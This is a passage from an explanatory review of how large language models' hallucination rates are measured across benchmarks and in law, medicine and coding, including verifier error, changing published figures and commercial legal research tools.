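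The contrast is sharper on a task that asked for scientific references supporting false statements, where the right response was to refuse. Alpaca 7B, an early and weak model, invented 72% of the references it gave, and GPT-4 invented 33%. But Alpaca answered 3% of the prompts and GPT-4 answered 48%, which gave them utility scores of 0.97 and 0.52. The share of invented references matters to someone who already has a list from one of these models, while the share of prompts answered matters more to someone worried about chatbots making false claims look scientifically supported.

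On the prompts about impossible meetings, any answer that doesn't deny the meeting is a hallucination by definition, so every model has a hallucination score of 100%. That includes GPT-4, which answered almost none of these prompts. The 100% inflates GPT-4's average over the three tasks that call for refusal. That average is 66%, but it would be 33% if the meetings task counted as 0%.

None of these measures captures whether an answer is complete or helpful. Alpaca imported no nonexistent packages and had one of the highest utility scores for code, 0.96, but Ravichander and colleagues note that it often failed to produce useful programs. Code that imports very few packages has few chances to import one that doesn't exist.

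### How often the verifier is wrong

A hallucination rate is only as accurate as the verifier used to measure it. Deciding whether an article supports a sentence requires judgement, and benchmarks mostly leave that to another language model. Ravichander and colleagues compared three such verifiers with their own annotations of 100 items per task. The verifiers matched the annotations on 91% of items for summaries, 92% for simplified texts and 83% for the impossible meetings.

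Agreement of around 90% sounds good, but it can be inadequate when hallucinations are rare. If people's judgements are taken as the truth,

true rate = measured rate + missed hallucinations − false alarms

where each term is a share of all the claims checked. GPT-4's measured hallucination score for summaries was 3%. If the verifier misjudged 9% of its claims, at most 3% could be false alarms, because the verifier flagged no more than that. At least 6% would then be missed hallucinations, and the true rate would be between 6% and 12%. The 91% comes from one small sample for the whole task, and the verifier may well be more accurate on GPT-4's summaries than on those of weaker models. Even so, differences of one or two percentage points between the best models on this task mean very little.

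Fan and colleagues tested their verifier on ten answers to research questions. The answers contained about 120 claims, which two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check because they had to understand the cited papers first.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' verifier with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
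| SAFE, an earlier verifier, with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

On references, the verifier agreed with the students more often than the students agreed with each other. This is possible because the comparison used the students' consensus labels, which remove some individual errors. On content, the verifier did worse than a second person would. SAFE did worse still, and Fan and colleagues criticise it for reading only the short extracts that a search engine returns. If the supporting passage is in a table or footnote further down the page, SAFE may reject a true claim.

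The 12.1% disagreement on content matters less for GPT-5.2's 51.6% failure rate than a similar disagreement does for a rate of 3%. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2's true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 64%, which is high even at the low end. False alarms and missed hallucinations also partly cancel out when both are common. The students' own disagreement shows that some claims have no clear verdict, so even a perfect verifier would leave some uncertainty.

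### Figures that change while the model stays the same

A published hallucination rate can change because the test has changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower as a result, and the company warns against comparing scores between versions.

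Such a change would affect the three rates for short questions differently. Suppose the company removed 40 of every 100 original questions, all easy ones that Fable had answered correctly, and changed nothing else. Fable would be left with 39 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 others. Its accuracy would fall from 79% to 65% and its net score from 67 to 45, while wrong answers over all questions would rise from 12% to 20%. The benchmark's hallucination rate would stay at 57%, because its formula leaves out correct answers. That is an advantage when the difficulty of a test keeps changing, but new or corrected questions can still affect the rate by changing how often a model guesses.

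Changing the grader can also change scores. Jackson and colleagues originally used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the answers because it matched human grading better than the other models they tried. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Gemini grader with GPT-5.6 Luna, in an update that also changed the graders of two other tests and revised a fourth. Scores on the company's overall index rose slightly. Most models moved by less than a point, though one gained 2.7. The company attributes the increase to more robust grading, but the index combines many tests, so the increase doesn't show how much the hallucination rates changed.

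Developers' figures can be less stable. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement for Fortune. By 5:20 that afternoon the published rate had fallen to 2%, and by the following evening it was back at 4.2%. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Sol's published rate was therefore about three times Astra's at first, then nearly five times, then about three times again.

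OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the saved version of the model, the software around it and the run. That is plausible, but such variation is as large as Astra's entire rate. OpenAI also says its published scores are the best from any level of reasoning effort, so users at other settings may see worse results.

Outsiders can't judge whether the change from 4.2% to 2% was within normal variation. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the technical document published with the model gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and doesn't even include the number of test items. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores shifted around a launch, but he would like it to become standard for companies to report what changed in the test when they revise a score.

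## Rates across domains on the same benchmark

Rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare, partly because each benchmark tests different models. A benchmark that tests the same models in several domains avoids that problem. HALoGEN, HalluHard and AA-Omniscience all do this, although the domains are kinds of task in HALoGEN and subject fields in the other two.

People who cite these benchmarks often conflate three claims: that models hallucinate more in some domains than in others, that the ranking of models changes from domain to domain, and that a model's overall score is a poor guide to its score in a single domain. The first can be true when the other two are false. If every model hallucinated exactly twice as often in medicine as in law, the rates would differ, but the ranking would stay the same and a model's overall score would perfectly predict its score in each field.

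### How far the rates differ

HALoGEN has 10,923 prompts across nine tasks. Ravichander and colleagues tested 14 models on them, the strongest being GPT-4. These models are now old, so the differences between tasks are more interesting than the scores themselves. The table gives each hallucination score, the average share of unsupported claims in the responses where a model answered.

| Task | Prompts | GPT-4 | Lowest and highest of the 14 models |
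|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles | 1,278 | 3% | 2–70% |
| Importing packages in Python code | 1,085 | 4% | 0–7% |
| Simplifying a text | 1,000 | 5% | 5–47% |
| Writing biographies | 682 | 13% | 13–69% |
| Finding references for false statements | 1,780 | 33% | 33–78% |
| Counting and listing items | 1,014 | 63% | 63–94% |
| Listing more items than exist | 1,084 | 65% | 65–92% |
| Answering yes or no, with a justification | 1,500 | 86% | 39–89% |
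| Describing impossible meetings | 1,500 | 100% by definition | 100% by definition |

A typical counting prompt asks how many planets in the solar system start with the letter M, and then asks for their names. The prompts that ask for more items than exist have a false premise. One asks for two continents whose names contain the letter V, but there are none.

The gap between some of these tasks is larger than any difference between models. Every model scored at most 7% on package names and at least 63% on counting. Weak and strong models show the same pattern, so it isn't specific to GPT-4.

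GPT-4's 86% error rate comes from three narrow sets of yes-or-no questions. One set asks whether a number is prime, and the answer is always yes. The others ask whether a senator with a certain background ever existed and whether a series of flights connects two cities, and the answer is always no. Guessing at random would get about 50% right, so GPT-4 did much worse than chance. This shows a weakness on these questions, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 gets 86% of yes-or-no questions wrong in general.

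RedPajama-3B, one of the weakest models in the study, has the lowest score on this task, 39%. A model that answered "no" to every question would be wrong only about the prime numbers, which make up a third of the questions if the three sets are the same size. RedPajama's good result may therefore come more from a tendency to answer "no" than from knowledge.

HalluHard, from February 2026, uses newer models and fields that are closer to professional work. Fan and colleagues assembled 250 opening questions each for law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 for coding. They took 200 of the law questions from an earlier study of legal research tools and had a language model write the other 50 in the style of California bar exams. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published by 2023, and the medical questions from guidelines that were public before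 2023. Half of the papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and the other half more than 1,000. The coding questions cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir, including a request for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a method by which computers pass updates to one another.

Each conversation contains three answers from the tested model. To limit costs, the team judged only 100 conversations each in law, research and medicine, and at most five claims per answer. That gives up to 1,500 claims per field. In coding, the team judged all 600 answers from the 200 conversations. These are the rates without web search, in order of the average:

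| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 64.8% | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 51.8% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 37.2% |
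| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5% | 52.0% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 75.8% | 56.4% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | 63.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8% | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |
| GLM-4.7, thinking | 77.1% | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% |
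| Kimi K2, thinking | 80.1% | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |

These rates are high partly because a claim in law, research or medicine also fails when its citation is faulty. The 85.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 in medicine therefore doesn't mean that 85.6% of its medical claims were false.

All 15 models hallucinated more in research and medicine than in law, by 18 to 42 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so 1,500 claims provide less information than 1,500 independent ones. But even if each conversation counted as a single observation, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two fields would be at most 14 points. The rates in research and medicine never differ by more than 7 points for the same model, so there is little reason to think one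 field is harder than the other.

The coding column counts whole answers rather than claims, so its rates aren't comparable with those in the other columns. Coding has the lowest rate for 13 of the 15 models, but the check detects only code that refers to something that doesn't exist, so an answer can pass even if it wrongly explains how the code works.

The field results that Artificial Analysis publishes for AA-Omniscience don't show whether models hallucinate more in one field than in another. They appear as a heat map on which the best model in each field is green and the worst is red, so the best model in law would be green even if every model did badly there. The scores themselves would also be hard to compare across fields, because Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from several laboratories and kept a set that was hard enough. A field's average score therefore depends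 partly on how strict this selection was in that field.

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives hallucination rates from two benchmarks. On a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, the 15 best models introduced hallucinations into document summaries at rates of 1.8% to 5.4%. On AA-Omniscience, the rates of 26 models ranged from 22% for a test version of Grok 4.20 to 94% for gpt-oss-20B. The contrast resembles the one between summaries and open questions in HALoGEN, but it is weaker evidence because the two lists contain mostly different models and the AA-Omniscience rate is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly. Stanford HAI also cautions that the two scales are not directly comparable.

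The same report's chapter highlights give results from two different benchmarks in consecutive sentences, which makes them easy to misread. The first is the range of 22% to 94%. The second, a fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.2% to 64.4%, comes from KaBLE, which tests whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true.

Clearly, then, the same model can have very different hallucination rates on different sets of questions. It is less certain that models generally hallucinate less on law than on medicine, because each field in HalluHard has only one set of questions, and another set on the same subject might have given a different rate.

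### Whether models keep the same order

To see whether the order of models changes between tasks, Ravichander and colleagues ranked their 14 models by utility score, which also takes refusals into account. They concluded that no single domain is highly predictive of hallucination in the others. A rank correlation measures this. It is 1 if two tasks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The rounded utility scores in the paper give these values for five pairs of tasks:

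| Pair of tasks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Biographies and counting | 0.95 |
| Summaries and simplified texts | 0.93 |
| Summaries and biographies | 0.73 |
| Summaries and package names | −0.11 |
| Summaries and yes-or-no questions | −0.46 |

The two low correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Every model's utility score for package names lies between 0.91 and 0.96, so a difference of one or two hundredths can move a model several places in the ranking. On the yes-or-no questions, RedPajama-3B and Alpaca ranked first and second, although they ranked 11th and 14th on summaries. If they did well because they tended to answer no, the correlation of −0.46 reflects the choice of questions more than any difference in the models' knowledge.

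The high values also contradict a strong reading of the conclusion. Biographies and counting have little in common as subjects, but both require the model to supply the facts itself, and a model's rank in one predicted its rank in the other very well. The value of 0.73 between summaries and biographies is probably the fairest single example of the result, since both tasks separate the models clearly and neither has such an obvious flaw.

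Model rankings are more consistent across fields in HalluHard. Among the 15 models in the table, the rank correlation between two fields ranges from 0.72 (medicine and coding) to 0.96 (research and medicine). Part of the reason is that Fan and colleagues tested small and large versions from the same families, and the larger versions did better in almost every case. Claude Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 in all four fields, as Sonnet did Haiku. The exception is GPT-5, which was no better than GPT-5-mini in medicine.

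Choosing between the leading models is harder because their rankings differ between domains. For the five models with the lowest average hallucination rates, the rank correlation between medicine and coding is −0.6. Five models are too few for that correlation to mean much by itself, but some of the differences behind it are large. In medicine, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 72.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 had 85.6%. In coding, Opus had the lower rate, at 25.7% compared with 36.8% for GPT-5.2. Both gaps are larger than the 95% margin of error even if each conversation counts as one observation.

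This reversal is the best evidence in the three benchmarks that the better of two strong models can depend on the field. Its one weakness is that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions and judged the answers, and it might be biased towards OpenAI's models. GPT-5-mini also judged the coding answers, where Opus won, so a general bias can't explain the whole pattern. But a bias limited to questions it wrote itself could still have contributed.

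AA-Omniscience shows a similar pattern. Its 6,000 original questions cover 42 topics in six fields. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, they ranked 36 models by net score.

| Field | Model with the highest net score at launch | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus | Anthropic |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus | Anthropic |
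| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus | Anthropic |
| Business | GPT-5.1 | OpenAI |
| Health | Grok 4 | xAI |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 | xAI |

A change of leader is weaker evidence than a large reversal like the one between Opus and GPT-5.2, because two models with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. The fields average about 1,000 questions each, so a model like Claude 4.1 Opus, whose overall net score was 4.8, has a margin of error of about five points either way in one field. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero overall, so the competition at the top was close. However, all models answered the same questions, which makes comparisons between them more precise than the margin for a single score suggests. GPT-5 generated the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour models from the GPT-5 family.

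The table also covers models that newer ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2, have since overtaken. Version 1.1 is smaller, so its results for each field are less precise than the launch version's for models with similar scores.

The claim that model rankings change between domains is therefore reasonably well supported for models of similar strength, but not for models that differ greatly in strength. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5.2 should reduce hallucinations in all four HalluHard fields, while the choice between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 depends on the field.

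### What an overall score predicts

A benchmark's overall score averages its fields, so comparing it with the score in one of them is slightly circular. The field helps to determine the average that is supposed to predict it. A fairer test leaves the field out and ranks the models by their average in the others. For the 15 models in HalluHard, the resulting rank correlations are:

| Field to predict | Rank correlation with the average of the other three |
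|---|---|
| Research | 0.93 |
| Law | 0.91 |
| Medicine | 0.86 |
| Coding | 0.81 |

The overall score is thus a fairly good guide to how a model ranks in each domain, but some models are exceptions. DeepSeek-Reasoner was 11th of the 15 models on the overall average, but seventh in medicine and last in coding. On AA-Omniscience at launch, Grok 4 Fast was 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A company that wanted a model for science questions and considered only the ten best overall would have missed it.

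Models with almost the same average can also have quite different strengths. In HalluHard, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5-mini had average hallucination rates of 75.8% and 75.9%, but DeepSeek-Chat's rate was 7 points lower in law and 13 points higher in coding. In HALoGEN, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B had average hallucination scores of 34% and 36% on the six tasks that a model should answer. The larger model was much better at biographies but much worse at yes-or-no questions, scoring 84% against the smaller model's 58%.

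An overall score is an even worse guide to the rate in one field than to a model's rank. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate averaged 60.0% across the four fields in HalluHard, but its rate in each field was more than 15 points away from that average. The average also depends on weighting the fields equally. It would have been about 35% with only law and coding, and about 85% with only research and medicine.

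Stanford HAI supports the same conclusion with later models on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the strongest profiles across the six fields. Some other models did well in particular fields, especially technical ones such as software engineering and mathematics, but were weaker elsewhere. This evidence is less detailed than HalluHard's because the scores are scaled separately within each field. They can show that a model is uneven compared with its competitors, but not how many more mistakes it makes in its weak fields.

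General capability is an even less reliable guide. Jackson and colleagues compared net scores on AA-Omniscience with a broader index of ten tests, including mathematics, coding and tool use. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120B did well on the index but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they so often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Llama 3.1 405B did well on AA-Omniscience, although it ranked below the leading models of the time on many other tests.

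Testing a model on a small sample of questions from each field doesn't easily solve the problem. The public questions from AA-Omniscience are a good substitute for the full test overall. Across 86 models on version 1.1, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions. But the original public set had only 600 questions, or about 100 per field, which Jackson and colleagues warn is too few for reliable results by field. With 100 questions, a net score like Claude 4.1 Opus's would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way, which could hide the differences between leading models.

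## Measured rates in law, medicine and software

Studies of a single profession can test the products its members use, and experts can catch errors that a general benchmark would miss, such as a real court case with its outcome reversed. But these studies can't show whether the profession's questions are harder for models than another's.

### What goes wrong in legal research

The best-known type of legal hallucination is an invented court case, as in *Avianca*, where lawyers cited nonexistent cases and quotations generated by ChatGPT in a court filing. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that even a real citation makes a legal claim reliable only if the cited decision supports the claim, applies in the right jurisdiction and is still in force at the relevant date.

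*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found these subtler errors in commercial research tools. Westlaw's tool stated that in *Robers v. United States* the Supreme Court had treated the return of collateral as a return of part of a fraudulent loan, when the Court held the opposite. Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it. The cited cases are real, so a lawyer has to read them to notice the mistakes.

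The first large tests used general chatbots without retrieval. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked them about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) puts the hallucination rates in that study between 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, while Magesh's team, which included Dahl, reports averages from 58% to 82%. These models are now obsolete, and the figures are mainly of historical interest.

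### Commercial tools with retrieval

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. By early 2024 both were selling assistants that retrieve documents from the companies' own collections before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

Magesh and colleagues tested three of these products between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions, registered them publicly in advance, pasted each into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column below leaves out incomplete answers.

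| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI on the usual measure of hallucination only because it rarely gives a complete answer. It draws on articles by Thomson Reuters' in-house lawyers rather than cases and statutes, so it often has nothing relevant to retrieve.

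Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for errors. If errors were independent and equally likely in every word, Lexis+ AI would hallucinate in about 26% of answers of Westlaw's average length. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 17% and Westlaw's 33%.

The tools also tended to fail for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, but to 20% of those from Westlaw. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often when the retrieved documents looked relevant. A lawyer who read the sources listed with such an answer would have a fair chance of finding the correct rule in them.

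Grading legal answers is difficult even for experts. When a fourth evaluator independently graded 48 of the answers, the results matched the original grades 85.4% of the time. Differences of a few percentage points between tools would therefore mean little, but the 16-point gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI is probably too large for grading errors to explain.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study didn't include Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters complained, in a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, which was not its purpose. The researchers replied that the company had repeatedly refused them access to the right product. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* reports three refusals. After Thomson Reuters granted access, the researchers found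 that the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the study included types of question it rarely or never saw. Some questions were odd, such as one asking for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels. But only 22 of the 202 questions had a false premise like this, and the tools were most accurate on them, so leaving them out would have lowered the accuracy scores. Hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, which included practice questions for the bar exam.

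Both figures may be right for the questions they were based on. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test the claim that retrieval had solved hallucination. They did not present 33% as Westlaw's error rate in everyday use, because only the company knows what its customers ask. Thomson Reuters says that two lawyers graded each answer in its own test and a senior lawyer settled disagreements, but it doesn't give the questions.

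LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that "linked" meant a user could open the cited source through a hyperlink. That is a very weak guarantee. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it cited a real case decided by a different judge, a citation that was still "hallucination-free" in the company's sense.

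A lawyer who had relied on Lexis+ AI quoted this assurance from LexisNexis in a US case and was later fined $3,500, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). LexisNexis has since described its products as reducing hallucinations rather than eliminating them.

### Newer legal tests

The products have changed since then. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study covers neither. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of either company's current tools. The 17% and 33% rates therefore apply to products from spring 2024, although people still quote them as if they described legal AI in general.

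The closest substitute is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), which put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. To count as accurate, an answer had to be substantively correct, with no incorrect elements. Alexi's press release on Business Wire gives an accuracy of 80% for Alexi and 71% for the lawyers. The lawyers' 29% failure rate is a useful baseline for Alexi's 20%, but these aren't hallucination rates, because an answer can fail without inventing anything. The market leaders were also missing from the test, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted.

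*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight systems built by researchers, each combining one of two retrieval methods with one of four language models. The systems answered 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 about a national civil code in French. The study measured the share of claims that were hallucinated and the share of answers with at least one such claim.

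| System and source | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with keyword search, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5 with keyword search, civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with keyword search, civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |

These results give some idea of how errors cluster in legal answers. If GPT-5's errors on the GDPR had been independent, a rate of 1.5% per claim, with about 18 claims per answer, would have put at least one error in roughly 24% of answers, close to the observed 20.1%. For Llama the same calculation gives about 70%, far above the observed 45.8%, because its errors were concentrated in fewer answers, with more errors in each.

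The study also reports strict rates, which count only claims that the evidence contradicts. For GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% of answers, twice the ordinary rate of 8.3%. A stricter count of the same claims against the same evidence can't be higher, so the strict figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

False premises were a bigger problem here than in the commercial test. On a separate set of questions written by legal experts, Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates when the question contained a false premise. The main benchmark had only 13 such questions, too few to give a good estimate of the size of the effect.

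In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) isolated the error of citing a real case for the wrong point. The test, CaseHOLD, uses passages in which a US court cites a case and states its holding, the legal point that the case decided. The model has to choose the hidden holding from five options. Demir replaced the correct option with a similar holding from another case in 1,670 of 5,314 items and added a sixth option, "none of these".

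When "none" was the right answer, six generative language models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, and it answered 88.2% of the original questions correctly. In one example, all six models chose the same wrong holding. Jev, a specialised model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a holding in 30% of cases where "none" was right, but it also rejected 26% of the items that contained the correct holding.

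The generative models were mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so stronger models or more reasoning might give better results. The rate applies only when the right authority is missing, so a lawyer whose search nearly always finds the right case would see far fewer such errors.

### Why counts of court filings give no rate

Several public databases track court cases involving AI hallucinations. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) recommends those by Damien Charlotin and Princeton's Polaris Lab. According to Demir, one tracker listed 2,203 court matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support.

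Nobody knows how many filings are written with AI, so the count of filings found to contain false citations can't be converted into a rate. If lawyers filed three times as many AI-drafted documents and the share with false citations halved, the number with false citations would still rise by 50%. The count also grows when judges and opposing lawyers check citations more carefully. It leaves out false citations that lawyers removed before filing and those that the court missed.

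The trackers probably also underrepresent real cases cited for the wrong point, because these errors are harder to find than invented cases. A search for an invented case turns up nothing, but someone has to read a real case to see that a brief misrepresents it.

Automated checking doesn't yet solve this. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether models could find errors inserted into excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could take several steps to check each excerpt, found 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 59% of its warnings were false alarms.

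The counts do show that sanctions and newer models haven't ended the problem. Repeated tests are better evidence of how the models themselves have changed. Demir cites one study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations didn't fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

### Medical questions and patient records

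In medicine, a model may invent a drug interaction, attribute advice to a guideline that doesn't contain it, or report a diagnosis that isn't in the patient's record. Tests of medical knowledge and tests of record summaries both produce "medical hallucination rates", but a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

Exam-style questions usually come with a list of possible answers. A model that picks the wrong one may lack knowledge or reason poorly, but it can't invent a treatment if it only has to pick a letter, so the results are best read as accuracy scores. Open questions leave more room for invention. The medical part of HalluHard used open questions, and hallucination rates without web search were 73% to 96%.

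Some researchers plant a false detail in the prompt, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist, and count how often the model accepts it. This shows what happens when a doctor's note contains a mistake. The rate depends on how plausible the planted detail is, and it applies only to prompts that contain a mistake, not to ordinary questions.

The largest recent evaluation of patient summaries tested a tool in Epic's hospital record software. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises the preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, who collected 706 summaries from a seven-hospital system. They developed an automated detector on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. The detector divided those 671 into 40,452 atomic claims and flagged 11.79% of the claims as hallucinated.

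That is an average of about 60 claims per summary, seven of them flagged. Unless the errors were concentrated in a few summaries, most summaries must have contained at least one. The detector's labels matched the physicians' on 96.95% of 295 claims from five summaries. If it was equally accurate on the rest, the true rate would lie between about 9% and 15%, but five summaries are weak evidence for that assumption.

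A flagged claim might be an invented diagnosis or a small distortion of something in the record. The overall rate doesn't separate them, so it doesn't support Yesil Science's conclusion that nearly one in eight clinical facts was "fabricated". A hallucination rate also doesn't include omissions, and the tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Much of a hospital record is repetitive, so this doesn't mean that 94% of the information was missing, but leaving out an allergy could harm a patient more than many hallucinations would.

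Hallucinations were rare in another hospital trial, a Stanford pilot of an AI tool for discharge summaries, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. It reports that physicians generally rated the summaries as low risk, despite some omissions and inaccuracies. Physicians used the tool's text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

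The Stanford tool may well be better than Epic's, but the methods also differ. In the pilot, physicians reported problems they noticed while working, whereas in the Epic study a program checked every claim. Busy physicians will miss some small errors, and a program will flag some that no doctor would care about.

A trial of another generative tool in Epic's software, covering 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health, suggests that missed errors are a concern. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. How much a doctor edits a draft is therefore a poor measure of its accuracy.

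In an older pilot study, researchers at UMass Amherst and the company Mendel had GPT-4o and Llama-3 each summarise 50 detailed medical notes, and counted the summaries that contained errors. Clinical Trials Arena reports incorrect information in 21 of GPT-4o's summaries (42%) and 19 of Llama-3's (38%). Counted by summary, the Epic tool's rate would probably be higher than both, although its reported rate, which uses a different unit, is 11.79%.

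### Invented packages, functions and arguments

Code written by a language model can use a package, function or argument that doesn't exist. Many of these mistakes are easy to catch because the program stops with an error message. Invented package names are more dangerous, because an attacker can publish a package under the invented name.

In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models for code in JavaScript, Python and Rust. They repeated each request five times and looked up the imported packages in each language's main public catalogue. The hallucination rate is the share of responses with at least one invented package. The table shows five of the models and the average for all 11.

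| Model | JavaScript | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Llama-3.1 (70B) | 0.2% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 1.8% | 3.5% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 5.5% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.4% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 15.2% | 38.0% | 43.1% |
| Average of 11 models | 14.7% | 23.1% | 24.7% |

Hallucination rates differ more between models than between languages. Models with at least 70 billion parameters generally had lower rates, although Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate than the 8-billion-parameter version in two of the three languages. Some prompts were explicit requests for packages that don't exist. Models invented packages almost twice as often in response to these, so the averages probably overstate the risk in ordinary use.

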